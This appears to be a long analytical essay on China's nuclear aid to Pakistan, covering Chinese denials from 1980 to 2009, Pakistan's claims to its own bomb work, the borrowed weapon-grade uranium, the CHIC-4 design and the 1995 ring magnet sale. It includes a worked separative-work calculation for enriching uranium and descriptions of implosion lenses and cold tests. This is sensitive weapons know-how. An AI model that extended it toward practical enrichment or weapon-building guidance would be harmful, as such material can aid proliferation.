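The grade for the HEU evidence is the most open to argument, because the American officials spoke anonymously and Feroz Hassan Khan relied on A.Q. Khan, which leaves one named witness with a poor record. But the officials reported the same quantity, enough for two bombs, to the Wisconsin Project long before A.Q. Khan's papers appeared, so they could hardly have taken it from him.

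American files could probably change that grade, but the releases since 2016 have helped little. The State Department reports released in 2016 concern the 1960s. In May 2017 the CIA released another copy of its *Nuclear Proliferation Trends Through 1987* (1982), the estimate in which analysts had overrated Pakistan's progress. In December 2025 the National Security Archive obtained transcripts of talks between George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin from 2001 to 2008. According to News On Air's *Newly Declassified Records Highlight US, Russian Worries About Pakistan's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), the two presidents worried about Pakistan's arsenal and about continuing links between Pakistanis and foreign nuclear programmes. They were discussing what Pakistan might pass on, and the evidence for what it had received from China twenty years earlier still depends on the pages that the CIA withheld.

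## China's denials and its defence of cooperation with Pakistan

Since at least 1982, Chinese officials have denied helping Pakistan build nuclear weapons, but some of their denials cover only the present, others the future and a few the past. The Wisconsin Project published a long list of these statements, adapted from a speech by Congressman Benjamin Gilman in a 1997 House debate on sanctions against China. Gilman presumably picked quotations that would embarrass Beijing, but almost all of them have a date and a source, and many come from Chinese state media.

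### Answers to American questions, 1980 to 1982

In January 1980, a few weeks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, China's most powerful leader, Deng Xiaoping, met the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, in Beijing. According to the American record, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Brown said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's "nuclear explosive program" but would set the objection aside for the time being so that it could strengthen Pakistan against the Soviet Union. Deng replied, "That is a very good approach." He said that Pakistan had its own reasons, since India had exploded a device and the world had not seemed to complain, but that China opposed the Pakistani effort because it was "meaningless to spend money on such a program". He hoped the Americans would not mention it.

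Deng did not say whether China was helping, and Brown did not ask here. Deng objected to the expense of a Pakistani bomb, not its danger. The US intelligence estimate of 1983 dated a conditional Chinese promise of weapons technology to 1976, and if that is right, Deng left out the most important fact. Khan wrote that Deng personally approved the loan of weapon-grade uranium in 1982, according to a Washington Post article reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2009). Deng may have misled Brown, or he may have changed his mind later, perhaps after Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in June 1981.

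By August 1981, Chinese diplomats had a standard wording on proliferation. That month, the head of China's delegation to the disarmament talks in Geneva said that China did not "advocate or encourage" it and emphatically opposed nuclear weapons for "racists and expansionists such as South Africa and Israel". He did not mention Pakistan or promise that China would refrain from helping anyone.

In private, Chinese officials went further and denied that China had helped any country towards nuclear weapons or would do so, according to embassy cables from December 1982 published by the National Security Archive. They still gave no unequivocal answer about Pakistan.

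China's general denial already covered Pakistan, so its diplomats should have found it easy to deny helping Pakistan specifically. They may have seen the question as an intrusion into China's relations with a friend, or been reluctant to discuss a weapons programme whose existence Pakistan did not admit. Or they may have known enough to avoid a direct lie. By 1989 a ministry spokesman was willing to name Pakistan in a public denial, which makes the first two explanations a little less convincing, though the ministry's practice could have changed in those seven years.

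China's silence also hindered a British plan to build a nuclear power station in Guangdong, in southern China, using American technology that Washington would not release. *Guandong Nuclear Power Station* (1982), a Foreign Office minute to Margaret Thatcher before her visit to China, attributed the problem to American concern about Chinese involvement in Pakistan's weapons programme and "suspicions of Chinese reticence on this subject". It suggested she tell the Chinese that only American hesitancy stood in the way and that anything they could do to reassure Washington would help. China therefore had a strong commercial reason to issue a plain denial, but still did not do so.

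### Premier Zhao's toast

Zhao Ziyang made the best-known denial on 10 January 1984, in a toast at a White House dinner. China wanted American reactors, the Reagan administration wanted to sell them, and Chinese officials had agreed to a public statement that would meet American concerns. Zhao criticised the "discriminatory" Non-Proliferation Treaty but said that China did not advocate or encourage proliferation. "We do not engage in nuclear proliferation ourselves," he went on, "nor do we help other countries develop nuclear weapons" (Reagan Library 1984).

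Two days later the US embassy in Beijing reported Premier Zhao as saying that China "will" neither engage in nor assist proliferation, and praised this as firmer than the earlier language. Somebody noted in the margin of the cable that Zhao's statement did not cover future activities. Translation may partly explain the disagreement. Zhao spoke in Chinese, in which verbs do not change with tense, and the embassy was reporting on the statement as Beijing had published it, so "will" could have been a fair reading. American officials sought a private clarification, and the Chinese agreed that the pledge applied to the future but did not put this in writing.

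The administration also wanted to be sure that both sides meant the same thing by "assist". India had called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion, and a supplier could use the same label for a device it had helped to build. Richard Kennedy, the chief American negotiator, told Congress in October 1985 that the Chinese had made clear that their pledge covered all nuclear explosives.

Meanwhile, the agreement on reactor exports, which the two governments had initialled in April 1984, had stalled because Democrats in Congress charged that China was still helping Pakistan. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-China Pact Dispute Settled* (1985) reported that the administration had asked for specific guarantees and that China refused any further written commitment, saying that Zhao had already given his word. Kennedy flew to Beijing unannounced in June 1985 and came back with secret memoranda. According to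 a Washington Post report on Gilman's list, he wrote a summary of the talks himself and showed it to the Chinese, who called it consistent with their view of their own policies.

One source told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese had also said they had withdrawn two of their physicists from a Pakistani uranium enrichment plant. The article does not date the withdrawal. If the physicists were still there after January 1984, their presence is hard to reconcile with Zhao's toast, though they may have been there as students. Khan wrote that Chinese experts came to his laboratory "to learn the whole technology" of centrifuges. China could hardly have given this explanation in public without admitting that it was learning from designs Khan had taken from a Dutch plant.

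American officials who defended the agreement presented the toast as a turning point. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, told Congress in July 1985 that the pledge was "a historic and positive change in China's policies", which implied that China had behaved differently before. Chinese spokesmen never accepted this, and in later years they said China had always followed the policy. Congress approved the agreement in 1985 but barred any reactor sale until a president could certify China's record on proliferation, and no president did so until 1997.

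### The agreement of 1986 and the denials that followed

In September 1986, when Pakistan's foreign minister visited China, the two governments signed an agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation. According to the US embassy's report, the Chinese thought it would "underline the peaceful nature of Sino-Pakistani nuclear cooperation" and dispel "irresponsible rumors". It also let them repeat their policy against proliferation. However, the agreement is very weak evidence of whether China helped Pakistan build a bomb, because the two governments would have signed it whether they were cooperating only on power stations or wanted a cover for weapons work. It also came several years after the alleged deliveries of uranium and warhead drawings.

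Chinese officials made more specific denials in 1989. On 19 January Li Zhaoxing, a foreign ministry spokesman, said on Beijing Radio that nuclear cooperation with Pakistan was "entirely for peaceful purposes" and that the allegations about weapons were "completely groundless". On 30 May an unidentified Chinese diplomat repeated the denial to the US embassy. He said that since China had joined the IAEA, any country it cooperated with had to accept safeguards on the fuel and technology. He also denied that China was helping Pakistan with nuclear submarines, calling China "certainly the most backward in those technologies". He repeated Zhao's formula and added that "one could even say that China opposes nuclear proliferation".

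By April 1991 the embassy was describing such denials as routine. Chinese officials told it that they had given no help to Pakistan's weapons programme and had properly applied IAEA safeguards to their projects in Pakistan and Algeria. The assurance about Algeria soon looked doubtful. In January 1992 the embassy reported a Chinese official's reply to a French protest about China's nuclear work there: "We got caught this time in Algeria, but this will not happen again". The remark reached the Americans secondhand and did not concern Pakistan, but it suggests that Chinese diplomats could give routine assurances about safeguards that their own colleagues did not believe.

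### The argument for Pakistan's deterrent

Chinese officials argued that Pakistan had good reasons to want nuclear weapons and that the powers trying to stop it were hypocrites, but never claimed in public that China was entitled to arm Pakistan with them.

This argument started from China's longstanding complaint that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was unequal. After its first test in 1964, China called for the complete abolition of nuclear weapons and declared that countries without them had the right to develop them on their own, as it had done. The complaint was fair, and many governments without nuclear weapons shared it. But a right to develop weapons independently does not include a right to receive them, so the doctrine would excuse China's failure to condemn Pakistan's programme but not its gift of a warhead design. China was also one of the five countries that the treaty allowed to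 keep their weapons, and it stopped being an outside critic when it joined in 1992 and accepted that privilege.

In 1979 Chinese officials advised Washington to help Pakistan against the "Soviet peril" and not to punish it over its nuclear programme, because doing so would be "cutting off your nose to spite your face". In 1991 they described the programme as "defensive" and as a "check" on Indian "hegemonism". They rejected India's claim that China's arsenal had driven it towards the bomb, refused to discuss that arsenal, and said that only the United States and the Soviet Union could broker a settlement in South Asia.

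These positions do not fit together well. If Pakistan's bomb was a defensive answer to a stronger neighbour that had defeated it in war, India could say the same about China, which had defeated it in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later. The Chinese accepted this reasoning for Pakistan, their friend, but not for India, their rival. The concern they professed in the same conversations about a nuclear arms race in South Asia would have been more persuasive if they had offered to include some of their own weapons in negotiations.

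At an arms control conference that China hosted in November 1992, eight months after it joined the treaty, some Chinese participants said that the nuclear standoff between Washington and Moscow had created "a de facto political stability that prevented direct conflict", according to the embassy's partly garbled cable. They asked why "other rival states", such as India and Pakistan, should not have the "same chance to prevent conflict". Most of the Chinese participants did not share this view. The National Security Archive suggests that it may have been close to the thinking of officials who had supported nuclear help for Pakistan. No document confirms this, but the argument is the closest on record to a Chinese defence of the policy that China denies having had.

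The argument has some force. India and Pakistan had fought three wars by 1971, and a weaker country that fears a fourth has a serious reason to want a deterrent. But the same reasoning would have justified a Vietnamese bomb to keep out the Chinese army after the border war of 1979, which the argument's supporters can't have wanted. The superpowers' leaders also had hours or days to think in some crises, whereas India and Pakistan share a border and a missile fired from one would reach the other in minutes.

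### After Libya and the Khan papers

The Chinese foreign ministry had for years dismissed reports of nuclear assistance to Pakistan as groundless, but it did not do so after a Chinese warhead design was found in Libya, the one occasion when there was a document. On 17 February 2004, two days after the Washington Post described the papers, the ministry's spokeswoman Zhang Qiyue said that China was "seriously concerned" and was trying to get more information. Rediff reported that when a journalist asked whether she could deny the story, she answered that the ministry had seen only news reports and that she had nothing to add. She probably had not seen the papers, which American and international inspectors were keeping secret, so her caution was not an admission.

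The ministry also announced an investigation. Burr wrote in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show That, For Over Fifteen Years, Beijing Rebuffed U.S. Queries* (2004) that publishing the results would be a great victory for transparency, but that Beijing was more likely to keep its decisions on Pakistan secret. Later that year, the Jamestown Foundation's *A.Q. Khan's China Connection* found that the ministry had said nothing more about the outcome.

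According to the Jamestown Foundation's article, many countries and the IAEA wanted a thorough inquiry into Khan's network, while the Chinese foreign ministry urged Pakistan to investigate "properly" and finish "quickly". The article also reports that a senior member of Pakistan's ruling party told a journalist that Chinese officials feared Khan would publicly describe his dealings with China. This is hearsay from an unnamed politician, and the article is hostile to Beijing throughout, but the ministry's public preference for a quick inquiry is consistent with the claim.

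In September 2009, when the first of Khan's papers appeared in the press, another spokeswoman, Jiang Yu, again answered in general terms. Rediff's *China says never engaged in nuclear proliferation* (2009) quotes her as saying that China firmly opposed proliferation in any form and, as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had always strictly met its obligations. That November the ministry declined to address Khan's specific claims about the uranium and the drawings, and told the Washington Post that China, a treaty member since 1992, strictly observed its duty to prevent proliferation. Neither reply, as reported, mentioned any findings from the 2004 investigation.

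### Which denials fit the record

Several of these statements could be true even if everything Khan wrote about the early 1980s is true. The ministry's reply of November 2009 refers to duties China took on in 1992, ten years after the alleged flight from Urumqi. The diplomat who told the embassy in May 1989 that China insisted on safeguards was referring only to the years since it joined the IAEA in 1984, although he put no such limit on his denial of help with weapons. A spokesman's claim in 1997 that China had never transferred "nuclear weapons" is literally correct on the known evidence, because nobody has shown that Pakistan received a finished warhead.

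Zhao's toast did not mention the past, so a delivery in 1981 or 1982 would not make his words false. They were false, or soon became so, if Chinese experts were still advising Pakistan's bomb designers in the following years, as officials told Warrick and Slevin in 2004. If China turned the uranium loan into a gift in 1985, as Khan claimed, that would also have broken the pledge, at least in the sense that the Chinese had privately confirmed.

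Other denials cannot be defended in this way. In December 1982 Chinese diplomats said privately that China had not helped any country develop nuclear weapons. In October 1997 the ministry spokesman Shen Guofang said that China had never transferred nuclear weapons "or relevant technology" to any country, and that it had "never done it in the past". A warhead design is relevant technology on any reading. The papers from Libya are the best evidence for any of the transfers. If the specialists who examined them are right that they contain a Chinese warhead design, both statements were untrue.

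Shen's denial in March 1996 was also too broad. He said that China had "never transferred or sold any nuclear technology or equipment to Pakistan", but China had already reported the sale of a power reactor at Chashma. Gilman's list cuts off the quotation after "Pakistan", and the missing words may have limited the denial to weapons.

The diplomats may not have been lying, because the foreign ministry did not run China's weapons plants and the people who did had good reason to keep it uninformed. China used a similar excuse in 1996. CNN's *Sanctions averted, China says it upholds nuclear treaty* (1996) reports that China told the Americans its central authorities had not known about a firm's sale of ring magnets. But ignorance can explain only the early denials. Fred McGoldrick, a senior State Department official under Reagan and Clinton, told the Post that the United States learned of the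 design and uranium transfers in the 1980s. "We did confront them, and they denied it," he said. After that, the ministry knew what the accusation was and could have asked its own government.

China has also never used its best legal defence, which is that the exchange did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither country had signed it. Khan made this argument in writing, and it was correct for the early 1980s. Chinese officials could have made it at any time, but they would have had to admit that earlier denials were false and expose Pakistan. Until 1997, China could also have lost its access to American reactors, because US law requires an end to nuclear exports to countries that help others get the bomb. These consequences seem enough to explain the denials, whether or not the officials who made them felt any guilt about the transfers.

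### Documents that could settle it

The United States holds some of the most useful evidence. Kennedy's summary of the June 1985 talks would show what the Chinese were willing to accept about Pakistan, and perhaps what the two physicists had been doing there. The record of the confrontation that McGoldrick remembered would show which transfers the Americans raised and whether China denied each one or gave only its general answer.

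American officials also told the Post that particles on nuclear-related materials from Pakistan, many with "signatures" characteristic of China's bomb programme, had confirmed the connection. The laboratory results, together with a record of where the samples came from, would be stronger evidence than any diplomatic paper. They might still not prove the gift of 50 kilograms, because by Khan's account equipment and technicians travelled between the two countries for years and could have carried a few particles with them.

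Only Chinese records could show whether Deng approved a loan of uranium in 1982, what answer Pakistan received in 1985 and how much the foreign ministry knew when it issued its denials. Only they could clear China, for instance by showing that it refused Pakistan's request. If the ministry completed its 2004 investigation, the findings would be the easiest of these records to release. Washington also has reasons to keep its files closed. McGoldrick said that the United States had never raised the transfers in public because "this is diplomacy; you don't do that sort of thing" to a government whose behaviour you hope to change.

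## Pakistan's claim that the bomb was its own work

Pakistan's government denies the transfers as firmly as China's does. When the Washington Post published A.Q. Khan's account in November 2009, a Pakistani foreign office spokesman, Abdul Basit, called it "baseless", according to a news agency report in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's journal. He said nuclear cooperation with China had always been "above board" and accused the newspaper of diverting attention from the help other states had given India.

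Pakistani scientists and historians make a better case than the spokesman did. Some accept that Chinese uranium and a Chinese warhead design reached Pakistan. They argue that Pakistanis still did most of the work, and that China was a partner that received as much as it gave.

### Centrifuges from Europe

In May 1972 Khan joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco, the company through which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were developing centrifuges for civilian use. He was supposed to see only confidential papers, but according to a report by Dutch activists cited in the Los Angeles Times, he saw top-secret files on every aspect of enrichment over three and a half years. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) records that Dutch prosecutors later dropped their case against him, partly because they could not obtain the documents he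 had taken.

China had no better centrifuges to offer, and Khan said its enrichment effort was lagging. Pakistan can therefore fairly say that the core of its uranium programme did not come from China, though "its own work" is an overstatement because the centrifuges were based on Urenco's designs. Khan's engineers contributed the labour of building the machines and keeping them running. By 1978 they had enriched some uranium to 3 per cent at small sites near Islamabad, according to the Washington Institute. Their main plant, at Kahuta, began operating around 1980.

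### PAEC's bomb design

Khan's fame has obscured the work of PAEC, which designed the weapons that Pakistan tested in 1998. Mansoor Ahmed, a Pakistani scholar at the Australian National University, has tried to correct this. His *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb* argues that in the 1960s, long before India's test, Pakistan's nuclear officials were already seeking a latent weapon capability, meaning civilian skills and plants that could also serve a bomb programme. According to *Pakistan’s Nuclear Program Was Never Just a Weapons Grab*, an article on the Pakistani defence website Quwa, he regards the usual story of "procurement, smuggling, and borrowed technology" as largely a myth. In an interview for Quwa's *Pulse Check Season 1, Episode 7*, he discussed how a 1964 visit to India's Trombay nuclear complex shaped the thinking of Munir Khan, PAEC's later chairman.

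Ahmed explains why Pakistan had trained physicists when Bhutto wanted a bomb. Around September 1972 Abdus Salam, the Pakistani physicist who ran a research centre in Trieste, summoned a colleague named Riazuddin and told him to design one, as Hoodbhoy recounts in *The Man Who Designed Pakistan’s Bomb* (2013). Riazuddin's small group had to work out how little uranium or plutonium would be enough and how explosives could compress it, a job he later compared to that of "the tailor who tells you how much material is required". They had so little money that they paid for some of the literature themselves.

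According to Feroz Hassan Khan's *Eating Grass*, the main source for this work, the engineers who turned the calculations into hardware worked at the army's ordnance factories at Wah, about thirty miles from Islamabad, and became known as the Wah Group. Their hardest task was to make explosive lenses, shaped blocks of explosive that bend the blast wave so that it strikes the core evenly from all sides. More than thirty lenses had to fire within about fifty billionths of a second. Samar Mubarakmand, who ran the group's neutron experiments, said that nobody would sell Pakistan the special explosive, so PAEC built a plant to make it.

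PAEC carried out its first cold test on 11 March 1983 in a tunnel in the Kirana Hills, near the Sargodha air base in Punjab. In a cold test, engineers explode a complete weapon with natural uranium in place of the enriched core. The explosives compress the metal as they would in a real bomb, but there is no nuclear explosion. The team looks for a burst of neutrons from the initiator, which must start the chain reaction at the right instant. In this test the blast cut most of the cables, and the scientists thought it had failed until they found that two instruments had recorded neutrons. Munir Khan told President Zia that evening that Pakistan was ready to make a nuclear device.

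By 1995 PAEC had carried out twenty-four cold tests of different designs. Its staff claimed that nearly all of them succeeded, which led some people to suspect that the diagnostic team had manipulated the results. Cold tests also cannot measure a weapon's yield. But PAEC spent twelve years testing and changing its designs, which was real design work, whatever other drawings it had.

The Chinese design arrived in 1981 or 1982, early enough for PAEC to have studied it before the first cold test, which weakens the Pakistani case. The brigadier's own book suggests that PAEC did study it. He writes that in 1983 or 1984 Zia ordered PAEC to hand its bomb designs to Lieutenant-General Naqvi, the officer who had gone to China with A.Q. Khan, and that the Chinese CHIC-4 design was among them. He also describes PAEC's later deliverable bomb as CHIC-4 reduced to less than half its original size. PAEC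 could hardly have set up the explosives plant and trained the lens makers in the few months after the drawings came, so much of its work was independent, but its weapon probably relied on the Chinese design.

The rival KRL's progress gives a rough idea of how much time a set of drawings can save. In May 1981 Zia told A.Q. Khan to develop a separate bomb design. Zia distrusted Munir Khan, who had been loyal to Bhutto, and wrongly suspected that PAEC employed members of the Ahmadi religious minority on secret work. KRL held its first cold test in March 1984, less than three years after it began, whereas PAEC had taken more than ten. But a KRL official had arrived at the explosives factory with PAEC's own lens specifications a fortnight after Naqvi collected them, so KRL was copying from PAEC as well as from China.

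The Pakistani claim also covers plutonium, although Khan listed a reactor and a reprocessing plant among China's contributions. According to *Eating Grass*, Munir Khan insisted that the Khushab reactor, which PAEC began building in 1987, was entirely Pakistani, and a consortium of twenty local companies worked on it. The engineers adapted the design of CIRUS, the reactor that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test.

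Even by the brigadier's account, Pakistan had a good deal of foreign help with plutonium, nearly all of it European. A Belgian firm designed the building for the small reprocessing plant near Islamabad, and the French had handed over about 95 per cent of the blueprints for the large one at Chashma by the time they left. PAEC bought towers in the Netherlands for a heavy-water plant through an Arab businessman, who declared them as petrochemical equipment. Ahmed is right that PAEC had more than smuggled parts to work with, but it did smuggle some equipment. None of this help contributed to the first bombs, because the Khushab reactor did not start up until 1998.

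### The centrifuge plant at Hanzhong

In the letter to his wife, Khan wrote that Pakistan "put up a centrifuge plant" at Hanzhong, about 250 kilometres south-west of Xi'an, and sent 135 C-130 loads of "machines, inverters, valves, flow meters, pressure gauges". Inverters supply the high-frequency current that drives the rotors, and the other fittings control the gas, so he was describing the equipment for a working plant rather than a few samples for Chinese engineers to copy. He gives no dates for the flights, but over the fifteen years of cooperation he mentions, they would average nine a year, which an air force with C-130s could easily manage.

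No published document confirms the number or shows how much the plant produced. Burr thinks that when American analysts wrote in 1983 of Chinese "involvement" in Pakistan's enrichment programme, they probably meant that Pakistan was sharing centrifuge technology with China. But the CIA blacked out much of the analysts' writing on the subject, and Burr cites *Eating Grass* for the details. The Wisconsin Project, by contrast, reported that Chinese scientists appeared at Kahuta soon after April 1984 and helped Pakistan enrich uranium to weapons grade. Khan says that Chinese experts came to learn. Both could be true, since engineers who had run copies of the same machines in China might well have had useful advice.

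Brigadier Feroz Hassan Khan traces the partnership to a civilian reactor. In December 1976 Canada stopped supplying fuel, heavy water and spare parts to KANUPP, the power reactor it had built in Karachi. Bhutto then offered to show China the reactor's Western technology in return for help keeping it running. The Chinese had not had access to a Western nuclear plant before, and Khan thinks the trust created by the offer led to the wider nuclear cooperation.

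His sequence conflicts with A.Q. Khan's, in which Mao and Bhutto agreed on a nuclear bargain months before Canada withdrew. The KANUPP deal may have expanded an existing partnership. But both Pakistanis describe an exchange between partners, motivated at least partly by barter. This account is more flattering to Pakistan than the American one, in which China armed a weaker friend.

### The borrowed uranium

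Zia asked China for uranium after an earthquake in 1981 destroyed many of Kahuta's centrifuges. A.Q. Khan said he was at Urumqi when Chinese soldiers packed the borrowed metal into lead-lined boxes, each holding ten one-kilogram ingots.

A loan made sense for both sides because Pakistan needed the uranium only until it could make its own, and China could expect to get back material that was hard to produce. According to Khan, Pakistan had made a few bombs from its own uranium by 1985. He said that he asked China that year, with Zia's permission, whether it wanted its uranium back, and learned that it was now a gift.

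Khan claimed that Pakistan never needed the Chinese metal for its first bomb, but his reputation depended on Kahuta's output. Other evidence on when Kahuta first produced weapon-grade uranium gives his account little support. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the plant started in 1984, had serious problems, and produced highly enriched uranium (HEU) only from 1986. If so, Pakistan had no bombs of its own making in 1985, and the Chinese ingots were its only weapon-grade metal.

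The Institute for Science and International Security (2015), a Washington research group, dates the first weapon to about 1984 and says that the first weapons used Chinese uranium and design data. This reverses Khan's order of events. The group's reasons are not conclusive, but its account has the advantage that it does not depend on Kahuta having worked well in the years when Khan was complaining about crashing machines.

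### Two years of output, or ten

The standard formula for separative work puts a figure on what China lent. Engineers assign a value to any mixture of uranium according to its share *x* of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The separative work a plant must do equals the value of the product and waste minus the value of the natural uranium fed in, where each value is the value per kilogram multiplied by the mass in kilograms. To make one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium while leaving 0.3 per cent in the waste, a plant must take in about 218 kilograms of natural uranium and discard about 217. The value per kilogram is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the natural uranium. The work required is therefore 1.758 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869), or about 193 separative work units (SWU). Fifty kilograms would need about 9,650 SWU.

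The Wisconsin Project's *Pakistan's A-Bomb Potential* reports that Kahuta had at least 1,000 centrifuges, each capable of 5 SWU a year, and FAS also puts the number at about 1,000 in 1984. At that capacity, the plant would have needed nearly two years to match the Chinese uranium.

Officials in London were less impressed by the machines. According to Nonproarchive's *Page 135 from FCO 372113* (2023), a summary of a 1978 British file, they estimated that a plant of 10,000 centrifuges could make 50 kilograms of HEU a year. If they meant weapon-grade uranium and waste of similar enrichment, each machine would do just under 1 SWU a year.

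| Assumed plant | Output in SWU a year | Years to match 50 kg of 90 per cent uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 machines at 5 SWU (the FAS machine count for 1991) | 15,000 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 machines at 5 SWU | 5,000 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 machines at 5 SWU, half of them working | 2,500 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 machines at about 1 SWU (the British rate) | 965 | 10 |

The British rate is probably too low for the machines Pakistan was running by the mid-1980s. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of nuclear weapons, quotes an estimate that Pakistan made about 210 kilograms of HEU before it stopped production in 1991. If Kahuta began producing HEU in 1986, it averaged around 40 kilograms a year, far more than 1,000 machines could have made at the British rate. Two to four years is a reasonable range for a plant still in trouble in the early 1980s. Mian, Nayyar and Rajaraman, in *Exploring Uranium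 Resource Constraints on Fissile Material Production in Pakistan* (2009), caution that published figures for the centrifuges conflict, so the range can't be narrowed much.

Pakistan had enough uranium ore. Making 50 kilograms of weapon-grade metal takes about 11 tonnes of natural uranium, and Mian and colleagues list Pakistani production at about 23 tonnes a year from 1980. China's help was valuable mainly because it saved Pakistan centrifuge time.

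For the same reason, the partly enriched gas that Khan lists may have helped Pakistan more than the ingots. Five tonnes of UF6 contain about 3.4 tonnes of uranium. Producing that much uranium at 3 per cent enrichment takes about 11,600 SWU by the same formula, or more than two years of work for 1,000 good machines. If KRL fed this gas into its centrifuges, the plant could have made 50 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in about ten months instead of nearly two years.

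### How much earlier the bomb came

Extra uranium would have advanced the first bomb only if Pakistan was short of uranium. The 1982 American estimate of five to ten uranium weapons by the end of 1986 seems to fit an enrichment plant that worked. A thousand machines at 5 SWU a year each, running without a fault for five years, would have produced about 130 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, enough for five bombs at 25 kilograms each or eight at the 15 kilograms that the Wisconsin Project assumes. Burr's judgement that Pakistan barely had one weapon in 1987 suggests that the real plant produced far less, although Burr relies on *Eating Grass*, so the two are not independent sources.

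Burr's date is hard to reconcile with Khan's. If KRL promptly made the Chinese metal into two cores in 1985 and added them to "a few bombs" of its own, Pakistan had at least four or five weapons two years before the date when Burr says it barely had one. Cores are not complete weapons, and an official might count only devices that were ready to use, but that would narrow the gap without closing it. Khan's figure for Pakistan's own bombs is the most likely to be wrong. He was also inconsistent about readiness. The Washington Institute quotes his claim that Pakistan could have exploded a device at three days' notice by August 1984, but elsewhere he put it at a week's notice that December.

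An estimate of the time saved therefore depends on which account of Kahuta is correct:

- If Khan is right that the plant had made enough for a bomb by 1982 or early 1983, the Chinese uranium did not bring the first weapon forward at all. It added two weapons to a small stock.
- If FAS is right that weapon-grade production began in 1986, Pakistan would have finished its first home-made core in late 1986 or 1987. With the Chinese ingots it could have assembled a crude bomb soon after the cold test of March 1983, three to four years sooner.

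The later date for Kahuta's production is more believable because it fits the machine failures and the single weapon of 1987. If that date is right, China's help meant that Pakistan could have built a bomb in an emergency about three years sooner than it could have alone. Whether anyone assembled one from the Chinese metal before 1985 is unknown.

The capability insured Pakistan against the loss of Kahuta. Had Israel or India destroyed the plant in 1983, Pakistan would still have had enough material for two weapons. The capability was a poor deterrent, however, because KRL's bomb was so large that only a C-130 transport plane could carry it, with no assurance of hitting its target. The brigadier believes that Pakistan had an active deterrent of which India was unaware, but a weapon could not deter India if India did not know about it.

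The warhead design gave Pakistan confidence because PAEC's designers could check their calculations against a weapon that had worked. The Nuclear Museum states as fact that China exploded a Pakistani derivative of CHIC-4 in May 1990, though the evidence is weak. If it did, Pakistan had proof of its own version eight years before its public tests.

The time saved by the Chinese bomb design is much harder to estimate than the time saved by the uranium. Riazuddin's group had spent about five years on its conceptual design, and the Wah Group had its explosives ready by 1983, so the Chinese papers probably saved PAEC months of checking or a year or two of false starts. KRL, which had no weapon designers of comparable experience, gained far more from the papers.

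China's design did not give Pakistan a weapon that a fighter could carry. PAEC began work on one in 1988, after Zia took the bomb project away from KRL. An interview that A.Q. Khan gave to an Indian journalist during a military crisis in 1987 had embarrassed him, and PAEC was well ahead in any case. Its engineers had to shrink the bomb, make it rugged enough for flight, and add radar and electronic locks. At night, with the lights of the Sargodha base off, they loaded test devices onto one F-16 while a second waited to photograph the drop. After several years of attempts, a device dropped from an aircraft worked as intended in May 1995.

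The Wisconsin Project repeated a press report that Pakistan already had a workable bomb weighing only 400 pounds in the early 1990s, which would put the date earlier. This does not contradict the brigadier, because a light device is not yet a weapon that a pilot can safely release. Even if the earlier date is right, this work took Pakistan most of a decade after the Chinese deliveries, and no published account credits China with any of it.

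### Evidence from Kahuta and Hanzhong

KRL's production logs would be the best evidence of how much time the aid saved, because they would show when the centrifuges first made weapon-grade uranium and whether the Chinese gas went into them. A CIA paper of November 1985 on the people and organisations in Pakistan's programme might give an outside account, but the agency withheld everything in it about KRL and the centrifuges when it released the rest.

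Mian and colleagues report signs that early on Pakistan enriched some reprocessed uranium, possibly from China. Reprocessed uranium has been through a reactor and contains isotopes, such as uranium-236, that natural uranium lacks. Pakistan was not yet recovering uranium from its own spent fuel on any scale in the early 1980s, so finding these isotopes in its oldest weapon-grade metal would suggest a foreign source. Not finding them would prove little, because China could have enriched natural uranium too.

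Comparing PAEC's dated drawings from before 1981 with the Chinese papers recovered in Libya and with the device of March 1983 would test the claim about the warhead. If the 1983 device resembles PAEC's earlier drawings more than CHIC-4, the Pakistani scientists have a strong claim to have designed their own bomb. Chinese records of the Hanzhong plant, or the Pakistani air force's cargo manifests, would show whether 135 flights took place and what China got for its uranium. Pakistan is unlikely to publish its own records. It keeps the size of its stocks secret as formal policy, and the records that could prove its scientists right would also show what China gave them.

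## The 1995 ring magnet sale and whether pressure changed China's conduct

KRL was still buying centrifuge parts abroad in the 1990s. Between December 1994 and mid-1995, China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation (CNEIC), the trading arm of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), shipped it about 5,000 ring magnets for about $70,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (September 1996) counted three deliveries. China had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty less than three years before the first of them. The State Department confirmed the sale in a public report in January 1997 but named the seller only as "a Chinese entity", according to Kan's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (2006).

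### Why a $70,000 order mattered

The seller probably knew the magnets were for centrifuges, since they appear to have been made to fit them. Robert Einhorn, a State Department official who worked on the case, described KRL's magnets as "custom-built" at a hearing published as the U.S. Senate's *Proliferation* (1997). Bill Gertz, the Washington Times reporter who broke the story, wrote for the Hoover Institution that they were of samarium-cobalt alloy and had to be made precisely to withstand the speed of a centrifuge. However, they cost only about $14 each, and the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions* reported that such magnets also go into stereo equipment and windscreen wipers, and that US officials tacitly admitted Pakistan could make its own.

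The magnets could have greatly increased Pakistan's output of enriched uranium. If each centrifuge takes two magnets, 5,000 would equip 2,500 machines, nearly as many as the 3,000 that the Federation of American Scientists counted at Kahuta in 1991. At 5 separative work units a year each, 2,500 machines could make about 65 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium annually, enough for two or three bombs. But KRL would also have needed rotors and motors to build the centrifuges. The trade newsletter Nucleonics Week reported that the magnets were a "future reserve supply". If they were spares, they would have kept the existing plant running without adding capacity.

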